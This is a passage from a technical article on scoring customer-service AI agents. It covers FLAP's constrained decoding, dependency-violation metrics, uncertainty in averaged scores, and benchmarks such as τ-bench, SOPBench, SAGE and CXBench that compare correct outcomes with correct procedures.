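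Irrelevant flows in the prompt increased the number of edits every model's plans needed, presumably because a model that starts on an irrelevant flow, such as the hotel flow, will make the wrong calls. The effect on API violations was mixed, and that score can be misleading on its own. When Llama-13B was given only the relevant flow, its edits dropped from 8.7 to 5.6, but its API violations rose from 31.0% to 38.4%. Its plans were also shorter and less repetitive, so they contained fewer harmless calls and violations made up a larger share of the total.

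### Why Mistral followed the flow but broke the dependencies

Mistral-7B has the lowest rate of flow violations in the table, 3.1%, but the second-highest rate of API violations, 40.3%. Read separately, these rates give opposite impressions of its reliability. They differ so much because Mistral wrote 4.8 calls per plan, fewer than the gold plans' average of 6.84.

Plan A, which Mistral wrote, has one call for each flow step, so it gets a perfect flow score. But two of its three calls lack the data they need because the plan leaves out the calls that would supply it.

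The gap between Mistral's average of 4.8 calls and the gold plans' 6.84 is proportionally larger than it looks. The gold plans printed in the paper average 4.9 calls without the dummy calls that open and close a session, and 7.9 with all three. The published 6.84 therefore seems to include about two dummy calls per plan. If Mistral's average includes them too, it made fewer than three real calls per plan where nearly five were needed. Adding two dummy calls to Plan A gives five calls and a violation rate of 40%, very close to Mistral's averages. This is consistent with most of the 260 plans looking like Plan A, but one plan can't show that they did.

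If a model follows the flow closely but leaves out whatever the flow doesn't mention, the company can start with an easy fix and rewrite the step as "look up the airport codes, then suggest flights". A model with many flow violations needs a different fix, because it isn't following the text it already has.

### How FLAP's decoding works

Roy and colleagues instead changed how the model picks its words. Their decoding method, FLAP, needs no extra training. It starts with the two dependency graphs, for APIs and for flow steps, and then repeats the same procedure for every token the model writes:

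1. **Find the permitted calls.** FLAP keeps a list of the calls and steps already completed. A call is permitted if the plan doesn't contain it yet and all its prerequisites are on the list.
2. **Look ahead.** FLAP takes the ten most probable next tokens and lets the model continue from each one, for up to 32 tokens, until it has written a whole thought and call.
3. **Score each continuation.** Four alignment scores measure whether the thought matches a permitted flow step, whether the call is permitted, whether the thought matches the customer's request, and whether the thought matches the tool's description. A small language model that measures similarity of meaning does the matching.
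4. **Check the format.** If the continuation breaks the required layout, its total becomes zero.
5. **Choose the token.** FLAP multiplies the model's own probability for the token by 0.3 and the total from the previous steps by 0.7, adds the two, and keeps the token with the highest result.

Suppose a customer wants to fly from New York to Chicago and the plan so far contains only GetAirports. Roy and colleagues illustrate the choice with five possible continuations:

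| Thought | Call | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| find a rental car | FindRentalCar | doesn't match the request |
| suggest flights | FindFlight | none, so FLAP chooses it |
| order the trip | OrderTrip | its prerequisites aren't done |
| search for flights | FindRentalCar | the call doesn't match the thought |
| create the trip | Create | not permitted, and in the wrong format |

If the other alignment scores are equal, a permitted call always gets a higher total score than a premature or invented one, whatever probabilities the model assigns them. The permitted call scores 1 and the other 0.1, and multiplying that difference by the 0.7 weight gives the permitted call a lead of 0.63. The model's own probability can contribute at most 0.3.

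They aren't always equal, so some violations remain. FLAP adds the four scores together, so a premature call can still get the highest total if its thought closely matches the request. It's also possible that none of the ten continuations might contain a permitted call. By contrast, the constrained decoding that Maninger and colleagues describe rules out forbidden tokens completely. In FLAP's formula, a zero in one score leaves the other three unchanged, so the formula doesn't support Roy and colleagues' statement that lowering the 0.1 to zero would turn their preference into a hard constraint. Repeated calls already score zero, yet MPT-7B still repeated 3.6% of its calls under the full method.

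### Results and running time

The table compares greedy decoding on Mistral-7B and MPT-7B with full FLAP and with a reduced version that doesn't match thoughts to calls. All three methods use thoughts and have all flows in the prompt.

| Model | Decoding | Calls per plan | Edits | API violations | Flow violations | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | greedy | 4.8 | 2.8 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 9 |
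| Mistral-7B | FLAP, full | 6.4 | 2.5 | 7.7% | 5.6% | 239 |
| Mistral-7B | FLAP, reduced | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.6% | 6.5% | 229 |
| MPT-7B | greedy | 16.1 | 12.4 | 29.6% | 11.9% | 14 |
| MPT-7B | FLAP, full | 9.4 | 5.4 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 216 |
| MPT-7B | FLAP, reduced | 9.4 | 5.0 | 1.3% | 6.1% | 378 |

For the Boston request that produced Plan A, Mistral with FLAP produced the gold plan. FLAP also made every plan readable and nearly eliminated API violations. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at once, and nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more likely tokens, are common alternatives to greedy decoding, but with them API violations stayed between 32% and 41%.

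The reduced version has the better edit and API scores for both models, but it also produced Plan B and its mismatched thought. None of the scores measures whether a thought makes sense, so the table would not show it if removing that component made the thoughts worse. Worse thoughts would matter to a developer who reads them to find out why an agent did something.

Mistral's flow violations rose from 3.1% to 6.5%. This may be partly because longer plans have more calls that can be put in the wrong place. Plan A, for example, has no step for requesting payment details, so that step can't come too early.

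Mistral's plans still needed two edits on average, so a violation rate of 3.6% doesn't mean about 96% of the plans were right. The paper doesn't report how many plans matched the gold plan exactly, which is the figure a company would probably want most.

The time per plan rose from 9 seconds to almost four minutes, too long for a customer to wait. The model writes ten continuations of up to 32 tokens each, so it may write 320 tokens to choose one continuation. Roy and colleagues also used slow software and a single graphics processor, which made the delay worse. Constraints can add much less time. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) enforced the format of tool calls with less than 5% extra time on a function-calling benchmark, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5%. Their method is for diffusion models,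 which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It works with any rule that a program can check by moving between a finite number of states. A dependency graph for a fixed set of tools is such a rule, though the reported tests cover other kinds of constraint.

### Scoring a method with its own rules

FLAP steers the model away from API calls whose prerequisites aren't done, and the API violation rate counts such calls using nearly the same graph. A large improvement in that rate is therefore close to guaranteed if the method works at all. It shows that FLAP can enforce a graph on a model that otherwise ignores it, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the plans are better for customers.

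The tests that Roy and colleagues ran to choose FLAP's settings show the two things coming apart. They varied the weight on the alignment scores, using Mistral-7B with only the relevant flow in the prompt:

| Weight on alignment scores | API violations | Flow violations | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 31.3% | 3.2% | 2.86 |
| 0.3 | 20.6% | 4.2% | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 7.1% | 2.55 |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 6.9% | 2.19 |

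Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 removed most of the API violations but left the number of edits where it was. (These tests used 65 of the 260 requests, which also count towards the final results. With only two settings to choose, the advantage is probably small.)

The edit count is better evidence because FLAP doesn't use the gold plan. It fell by 0.8 for Mistral and by more than half for MPT-7B, so the plans did improve. But the count isn't fully independent either, since the gold plan comes from the same flows and tools as the graphs.

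Yu and colleagues measured the size of a similar problem in CXBench. In the benchmark's normal mode, the agent drafts an action and the software submits it only after the customer confirms. In a second mode, the agent submits the action itself. With GPT-5.4, 20.8% of runs passed both the outcome and process checks in the normal mode and only 0.8% in the second. Most of that gap came from checks on the submission mechanism itself, so it isn't strong evidence for letting the software handle submission. Without those checks, the second mode scored 18.3%, and the remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

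Evaluators can do the same with any method that enforces rules, by scoring it again on criteria it doesn't enforce. For FLAP, they could hide a few arrows from the decoder and count only violations of those, or run the plans in a simulated booking system and count the correct bookings.

### What newer models do

No one appears to have published a rerun of FLAP's dataset, or of its full set of scores, on models from 2025 or 2026. Several studies cover parts of it.

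The closest study is by Ouajdi and colleagues, who tested two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 tasks. They counted the tools the models invented and compared call sequences. Unlike FLAP, their test ran the calls and returned error messages.

| Model | Invented tools | Similarity to reference sequence | Tasks with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, thinking off | 18.05% | 0.20 | 21.0% |
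| 4B, thinking on | 3.19% | 0.27 | 41.0% |
| 9B, thinking off | 17.25% | 0.22 | 25.0% |
| 9B, thinking on | 0.08% | 0.29 | 53.5% |
| 9B, trained on calls and answers | 0.07% | 0.38 | 86.0% |
| 9B, trained on reasoning as well | 0.06% | 0.23 | 17.5% |

Thinking made models invent tools much less often, whereas it had the opposite effect on nine of FLAP's ten models. The most likely reason is that developers have trained newer models to reason before they act, while FLAP only told its models to write a sentence first. The model in the last row is a real counterpart to the empty plan, since it invented almost no tools but gave a final answer in fewer than one task in five.

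Evidence on prerequisites is mixed, and the difference seems to depend on whether the instructions spell out the order. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four current open models in a simulated bank with explicit rules, such as verifying the customer's identity before disclosing anything. Across 144 conversations where order mattered, the models broke no order rules in three of the four setups. In the fourth, where the agent had to search for the policy instead of having it in the prompt, the models broke order rules in five conversations. Their main weakness was counting days, for example to decide whether a customer could still withdraw from a loan.

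On the other hand, *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B set the colour of a light without first turning it on, even though the tool's description required this. This is Plan A's mistake in stronger models. In *RecToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that make recommendations, failures to track dependencies between steps were one of GPT-5.4's two main problems at the hardest level, at 54.1%. Training also affects whether models respect dependencies. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) describes a model that, in 98 of 100 tasks, asked the customer a question and made a call that depended on the answer in the same turn. A version with additional training on customer-service tasks never did this.

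Newer studies also confirm that a good score on one measure is a poor guide to scores on others. Nathan and colleagues had 14 models write plans for contact-centre questions and scored the plans in two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 9.78 out of 10 for dependencies and the highest combined score, 84.8 out of 100. But when a judge compared each plan directly with the reference, only 30.5% of Claude's plans came close to it, compared with 45.7% of GPT-4o's with the same type of prompt. In Yu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the right outcome more often than GPT-5.4 (77.5% vs. 64.2% of tasks) but passed both the outcome and process checks less often (13.3% vs. 20.8%).

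### Averaging over plans

As with invented tools, the violation rate for a set of plans depends on how the evaluator combines their results. For Plans A and B, averaging the two rates gives 33%, pooling the calls gives 22% (two of nine), and counting the plans with a violation gives 50% (one of two).

Averaging over plans, as Roy and colleagues do, is better when models loop. If a third plan repeated permitted calls until it contained 91 calls, the pooled rate would fall to 2%, while the average over plans would be 22%. The pooled rate is useful for estimating how many faulty calls the company's systems will receive.

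An average can also hide large differences between plans. The standard deviation, which measures this spread, is often about as large as the average in the FLAP results. Without thoughts, Falcon-7B wrote an average of 56 calls per plan with a standard deviation of 56, so some plans must have been far longer than the average and many far shorter. Medians, or the shares of plans with no edits, one edit and so on, would describe such results better.

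The paper reports Mistral's rate of invented tools as 0.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.59 points. The standard deviation would be zero if every plan had a rate of zero, so at least one plan contained an invented tool. The paper seems to round these averages to whole percentages.

### How certain the averages are

The uncertainty of an average depends on the spread and number of independent observations. Mistral's average API violation rate is 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 23.9 points. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of 260, the number of observations, gives a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3 points.

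But the 260 requests are paraphrases of only 13 intents, with 20 for each. If a model leaves out GetAirports when a customer wants to fly from Boston, it will probably do so for Miami as well. A standard formula adjusts for this:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of requests, *m* is the number per intent, and *r* is the correlation between results for the same intent. If *r* is 0, all 260 count in full. If it is 1, the experiment has only 13 independent observations. The paper doesn't report *r*, but the table shows how much it matters:

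| Correlation within an intent | Effective number of requests | Margin of error for Mistral's 40.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | ±3 points |
| 0.5 | 25 | ±9 points |
| 1 | 13 | ±13 points |

FLAP's main result, a 37-point drop in API violations from 40.3% to 3.6%, holds even in the worst case, where only the intents are independent and the margin of error is about 14 points. The improvement of 0.8 in edits is less certain, because its margin of error is 0.5 if all the requests are independent but 2.1 if only the intents are. Adding more paraphrases would barely narrow these margins. A company that wants more precise numbers should write more kinds of request, such as a one-way trip, a group booking or a customer who already knows the airport code.

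Even if the averages were exact, they would cover only these 13 procedures and count each one equally. A company whose customers mostly want to cancel bookings should weight the scores by how often each intent occurs.

Comparing two agents on the same requests reduces the uncertainty, because difficult requests affect both. Huyut used this kind of paired comparison to test whether a second copy of the model should review each action. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% with the reviewer. The test uses only the 28 cases where the two setups gave different results. The reviewed agent did better in 24 of these and worse in four, a split that would be very unlikely if the reviewer made no difference. But Huyut's 156 cases have a milder form of FLAP's problem. They are 39 situations, each with two wordings and two levels of pressure from the customer, so the published margins for each model are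 probably somewhat too narrow.

A count of zero also needs a margin of error. If an agent breaks no order rules in 144 independent conversations, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.6% (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts). Very close rankings are uncertain too. In Yu and colleagues' results, the top two models, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, were one task apart, passing 26 and 25 of 120.

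### What a report should contain

A useful report shows counts as well as averages and keeps the scores apart. For Plans A, B and C, it would look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Plans and distinct intents | 3 plans, 1 intent |
| Readable plans | 3 of 3 |
| Fully correct plans | 0 of 3 |
| Missing calls per plan | 1.7 |
| Surplus calls per plan | 0.7 |
| Sequence distance, without substitutions | 3.0 |
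| Plans with an API violation | 2 of 3 (average rate 29%) |
| Plans with a flow violation | 1 of 3 (average rate 6%) |
| Plans with an invented tool | 1 of 3 |
| Plans with a repeated call | 1 of 3 |

With more data, each row should have a margin of error that allows for paraphrases. A second table should break the results down by intent, because an average of two edits could mean that every plan is slightly wrong, or that the agent handles most requests perfectly and fails completely at one.

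The report should also state how the scoring program treats unreadable plans, missing prerequisites and invented calls, and whether it counts session calls. Readers of the FLAP results have to guess at some of these rules, as the average length of its gold plans shows. If the agent uses a dependency graph to choose its calls, at least one score should be based on something other than that graph.

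A model's rank can change with the setup, so a report should describe the setup in as much detail as the model. In Huyut's tests of four models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its actions (93.6% of cases correct) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Readers need at least the exact model version, the provider, the prompt, the flows and tools it contained, and any checks that ran before a call went through.

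Finally, an evaluator should run the gold plans and an empty plan through the scoring program before any model's output. If a gold plan gets less than a perfect score, the reference or the program has an error. The empty plan should fail, and if it scores near the top, the evaluator has chosen the wrong headline score.

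## Scoring live conversations

A live conversation involves API arguments, tool errors and a customer who may leave out facts, none of which appear in a FLAP plan. The scores described so far still work on the conversation's trace, provided the reference matches what happened in that conversation.

Suppose CreateTrip fails during the Boston booking. One agent tells the customer and hands the conversation to a member of staff. Another ignores the error, asks for card details and calls OrderTrip, even though the trip doesn't exist. The second agent scores higher against the fixed gold plan because it made all six calls in the right order, while the first missed two.

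### Adapting the reference to events

The dependency graphs show which calls to remove. The evaluator starts at the failed call, follows the arrows forward and deletes every call they reach. CreateTrip has an API arrow to OrderTrip and a flow arrow to GetPayInfo, so the evaluator deletes both. In the adapted reference, the failed CreateTrip is followed only by an explanation to the customer or a handover. The first agent now gets a perfect score. The second has two surplus calls, and both violate a prerequisite because a call that returned an error doesn't count as completed.

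Other events change the reference in similar ways:

| Event | Change to the flight reference |
|---|---|
| FindFlight times out | Allow a retry |
| FindFlight returns no flights | Remove the four later calls and require the agent to tell the customer |
| The customer picks a different date after confirming | Require a new FindFlight and a new Confirm before CreateTrip |
| The customer declines the trip | Forbid CreateTrip and OrderTrip |

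The evaluator should remove calls only when the agent didn't cause the failure. If CreateTrip failed because the agent made up a flight ID, removing the remaining booking calls would excuse the mistake. The cause is easy to identify in a test that triggers failures on purpose, but in production someone has to read the error messages.

The evaluator also needs a reference for checking arguments. It can't write down the correct flight ID in advance, but it can specify where the ID must come from. The ID in CreateTrip must appear in the latest search results and match the flight the customer chose. Each confirmation must also be tied to a specific flight, since a "yes" to flight 12 doesn't authorize flight 15. In CXBench, the benchmark behind the banking example at the start, Yu and colleagues store a hash (a short code calculated from the contents) of the draft with each confirmation. If the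 agent changes the draft afterwards, the old confirmation no longer matches.

Messages to customers can also have several correct versions. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses real support tickets from Alibaba's cloud business. In one, a customer asked how to tell which tables had synchronized. An agent could reasonably ask whether the customer was using an offline task, or name either of two pages to check. The log contained only the agent's question about the offline task, so comparing replies with the log would mark both direct answers wrong. Ma and colleagues added alternative replies to the references for their tests and training, which roughly doubled the number of references.

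### Outcome checks in τ-bench and τ²-bench

An outcome check avoids much of this work. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the goal state that Yao and colleagues specified for the task.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the design to customers who have tools of their own. In its telecom tasks, the agent can turn on roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode or restart the phone. Each task can use any of five checks:

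| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Database | the final records match the expected ones |
| Status assertion | a condition holds at the end, such as "the phone is connected" |
| Communicated information | the agent's replies include the required facts |
| Natural-language assertion | a written statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause" |
| Action matching | every call in the reference solution occurs in the trace |

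Action matching is the closest to the scores in this reference, but it only checks for missing calls, so it would accept an agent that cancels a ride before authenticating the customer. The telecom tasks use only status assertions, so an agent that skips a compulsory diagnostic step still passes if the phone works afterwards. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that the original τ-bench can pass a return made without the customer's explicit confirmation, which its own retail policy requires. That gap is in the database check, which τ²-bench keeps.

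### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so one success says little about its reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. If the agent has made *n* attempts at a task and succeeded in *c* of them, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

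where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75%. There are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and in three of them both succeeded, so pass^2 is 50%. Since one attempt failed, pass^4 is zero.

Pass^4 separates agents that have the same average success rate. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^4 of 80%. One that has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass^4 of 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. The first agent is easier to deploy, because the company can send the requests that the agent can't handle to a person.

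The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, so it rises with *k* while pass^k falls. In *TAU manufacturing*, the data company Toloka tested models on manufacturing tasks it built on τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 60% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 6% all five times. Pass^k is the relevant figure here because a customer gets one attempt, and a second try can do harm, such as issuing a duplicate refund.

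Average accuracy is also a poor guide to consistency. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of a leaderboard for agents, rates how often repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, with 1 as the maximum. An agent with 83.1% accuracy scored 0.77, while one with 80.8% scored 0.65. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* measures how much of their accuracy agents keep under disturbances such as tool faults or reworded prompts. Tool faults made almost no difference to the top eight agents in that ranking, which scored from 0.97 to 1.00. Rewording the prompt lowered their accuracy more, with scores from 0.84 to 0.98.

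Evaluators can also apply pass^k to procedure by counting an attempt as a success only if both the outcome and the process are correct. An agent that books the right flight in all four attempts but asks for confirmation in only three has a pass^4 of 100% on outcome alone and 0% on outcome and process combined.

### What current models score

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translates the τ-bench tasks into Japanese, replaces American names and addresses, and repairs faulty tasks. It also tests some of the models on the English tasks. Each score is the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three trials.

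| Model | Airline, Japanese | Retail, Japanese | Telecom, Japanese | Airline, English | Retail, English | Telecom, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3 | 85.1 | 96.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
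| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.0 | 6.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

Developers have since released newer versions of some of these models, but there is little room left for improvement on the telecom tasks. When Barres and colleagues introduced those tasks in 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them. A newer set of banking tasks is harder, and the agent has to find the policy in a large collection of documents instead of getting it in its prompt. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lost card, where the agent must first identify all the customer's cards and then close the account if there are suspicious transactions. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard, Qwen3.8 Max scores highest at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7%.

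Kimi-K3's low Japanese scores are partly an artifact of the prompt, which asks for output in JSON. In Japanese, the model followed this instruction so literally that it sent customers JSON instead of sentences. Yano and colleagues plan to remove the instruction.

They also found faults in τ-bench. About one task in ten in the airline and retail domains has no reliable correct answer. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the card in the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on the six faulty airline tasks in English and 95.1% on the 41 that needed no changes. The original 2024 tasks were worse, and Princeton HAL lists known problems with 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

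The other fault, which made Model Y look better than Model X earlier, is that τ-bench treats an empty response or malformed JSON from the agent as a technical error. It retries up to three times and drops the attempt from the average if the problem persists. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline attempts with an empty response, yet its official score was 93.3%, above every model in the table. When Yano and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, it scored 28.7%.

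### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

A simulated customer can contradict its instructions, reveal a fact too early or give up. To measure such errors, Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. A critical error is one that makes the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | With any customer error | With a critical error |
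|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

With the airline customer, a flawless agent would have scored about 87%. The telecom customer made fewer errors because it uses tools to check the state of a simulated phone instead of making up answers from a description. The drop in critical errors is less certain than the drop in total errors. The 6% rate is three conversations out of 50, so the true rate could be between 2% and 16%.

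Even errors that don't affect the outcome can change a procedure score. If the customer offers card details in the first message, an agent that uses them may appear to have skipped GetPayInfo.

For the best agents, the simulated customer can now cause more failures than the agent does. Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read every failed attempt by GLM-5.2 on the Japanese tasks and decide what went wrong:

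| Domain | Attempts | Passed | Agent at fault | Customer at fault | Evaluation at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 150 | 134 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Retail | 342 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| Telecom | 342 | 336 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The agent caused only 34 of the 85 failures, or 40%. In retail, excluding attempts spoiled by the customer or the evaluation would raise its score from 81.6% to 92.4%. A language model made these judgments, so some may be wrong, but they show that a difference of a few points between two strong agents may have nothing to do with the agents.

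Scores on *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026), which tests only whether an agent follows a sequence, also don't show whether the agent or the customer failed, because each model played both. The agent had to collect 10 to 15 pieces of information from the customer in a fixed order, one question at a time, and a program checked the result. GPT-4.1 did best of the 11 models, succeeding in 76.3% of 200 trials, and the lowest score was 47.8%. Because every item has to be right, 76.3% corresponds to about 98% reliability per question if errors are independent.

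One way to test the agent alone is to remove the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written description of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. GPT-4.1 solved 18 percentage points more of the telecom tasks this way, and o4-mini solved 25 points more. The gap includes both the difficulty of guiding a person and the simulator's mistakes, so evaluators still need to read a sample of failed conversations to tell the two apart.

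### SOPBench tests the route and the result

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines an outcome check with two procedure checks, none of which needs a judge. SOP stands for standard operating procedure, and Nandi and colleagues' SOP-Bench, with a hyphen, is a different benchmark. The figures here come from the first version, published as *AgentOrca*, which has 663 tasks in five domains: a bank, a motor vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market.

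The benchmark has 78 service actions, which do what the customer asked for, and 45 verification actions, which check whether the agent may do it. To book a driving test, for example, the agent has to verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. A service action has 2.65 constraints on average. It may have a single constraint, several that must all hold, several of which at least one must hold, or a chain that the agent must verify in order.

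Li and colleagues wrote every constraint twice, as text in the agent's prompt and as code. The code runs alongside the conversation and determines what should have happened. Each run has to pass three tests:

- **Constraints:** the agent never carried out an action whose conditions didn't hold.
- **Database:** the final records match those produced by the version with coded rules.
- **Action graph:** the agent made the required verification calls before each service action.

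The tests catch different mistakes, as three possible driving-test bookings show:

| Customer | What the agent does | Constraints | Database | Action graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | checks both conditions, then books | pass | pass | pass |
| Qualifies | books without checking | pass | pass | fail |
| Is 15 | checks both conditions, then books anyway | fail | fail | pass |

Only the action graph shows that the agent in the second row made a lucky guess. To make guessing harder, Li and colleagues generated tasks by varying which conditions hold, so the same request is allowed in one task and forbidden in another.

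GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2% and Llama 3.1-70B 31.1%. The researchers ran the reasoning model o1 only on the healthcare tasks because of its cost. It passed 91.5% of those, compared with 73.9% for GPT-4o. Pass rates fell when the simulated customer tried to talk the agent out of a rule. These models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on it after converting the procedures into executable pseudo-code.

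The method depends on conditions that code can evaluate, such as an age or an account balance, so it can't measure whether the agent explained a fee clearly.

### SAGE mixes a rule engine with judges

*SAGE* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between language models and code. It converts each written procedure into a graph with decision nodes, where the route branches, and action nodes, where the agent acts. The route from a decision node can depend on a company record, such as an unpaid bill, or on a judgment that requires reading the conversation, such as whether the customer is angry.

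At each scored turn, the agent reports its classification of the customer, the path it intends to take through the graph, its action and its reply. Three judge models classify the customer independently, and the majority classification is used. A rule engine then combines that classification with the company's records and follows the graph to find the one correct path and action.

Shi and colleagues call the result deterministic, but only the second stage is. If the judges misread the customer's situation, the engine finds the path for the situation they reported and marks a correct agent down. Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges choose between two answers, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Language models tend to err on the same cases, so the real figure is probably higher.

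The scoring formula is lenient towards wrong actions, the errors that matter most. The logic score for each turn is 40% classification, 40% path and 20% action, and it makes up 80% of the total. Reply quality makes up the other 20%. An agent that gets everything right except the action therefore scores 0.84 out of 1. The path score is the share of the correct nodes that the agent's path includes. It ignores order and extra nodes, so an agent that listed every node in the graph would get full marks for its path.

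The separate scores are more useful than the total. Shi and colleagues tested 27 models in six industrial scenarios and found what they call an execution gap, in which models classified the customer correctly but didn't take the action that followed. They also found that models stayed polite with hostile customers even as their logic failed. A company that rates conversations mainly by tone would miss those failures.

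### CXBench: correct results, faulty procedures

CXBench measures how often an agent reaches a good outcome through a bad process. It has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six regulated domains. Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from US regulatory materials and merged the duplicates to make 53 rule cards. Each card states when a rule applies, what the agent must do, and what evidence in the trace would show that the agent did it.

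Seven models attempted every task once, for 840 runs in total. The agent achieved the right outcome in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8%) also passed the process check. The other 466 were false passes, which is 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of those with the right outcome.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
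| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, passed the outcome check about as often as GPT-5.4 but passed both checks in only three of its 120 runs.

The domains differ even more than the models:

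| Domain | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

Banking looks like the safest domain to automate if agents are scored on outcome, but one of the riskiest if they are scored on process. The healthcare outcome rate is so far below the others that an evaluator should check those tasks for errors before blaming the agents, as Yano and colleagues' experience with τ-bench suggests. Without healthcare, the overall rates would be 80.4% for outcome and 16.1% for both.

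### How much of the gap is strict grading

A run passes the process check only if it meets every requirement. The judge labels each finding critical, major or minor, but one failed finding of any severity fails the run. If an agent met each of 15 requirements independently 90% of the time, it would meet all of them in only 21% of runs. In CXBench, 20% of the runs that passed on outcome also passed on process. This similar figure is compatible with agents that do most of what the rules require.

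In one of the printed cases, a customer reported damage to an insured vehicle, and GPT-5.4-mini submitted the correct request for a review without checking whether the person was authorized to report the claim. That was a serious omission. The judge also flagged that the agent gave the required notices with its first draft but didn't clearly carry them over to the corrected one. A compliance officer might not care about the second failure, but either one alone would have been enough to fail the conversation.

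Yu and colleagues don't report how many runs would pass if only critical findings counted, which would be the most direct test of the effect of strictness. They did remove the fixed rules one at a time. The largest effect came from a rule that the agent must read the policy summary before checking the customer's authority, which comes from a company's workflow and not from the regulations. Without it, Qwen3.6-plus would have passed 24 tasks instead of 18. No other rule changed any model's total by more than one task, leaving aside GPT-4o-mini, which this test excluded. No single fixed rule explains the gap, then, but most of the rejections came from the judge:

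| Reason for the false pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 329 |
| Fixed rules only | 38 |
| Both | 99 |

These counts show what each part would have found on its own:

| Process check | Runs passing outcome and process | False passes, as a share of right outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 445 (53.0%) | 23.5% |
| Judge only | 154 (18.3%) | 73.5% |
| Both | 116 (13.8%) | 80.1% |

Nearly a quarter of the correct outcomes are false passes based only on violations that a program can prove. Including the violations found by the judge raises the share to 80.1%. CXBench's software submits each action itself after the customer confirms, which prevents some ordering mistakes that the fixed rules would probably have caught.

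A false pass in CXBench also does not establish that someone broke the law, because the researchers interpreted the regulations themselves and software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the rules.

### How the judge compared with people

The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol. One expert, also a software engineer, read 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini and gave a separate verdict on each:
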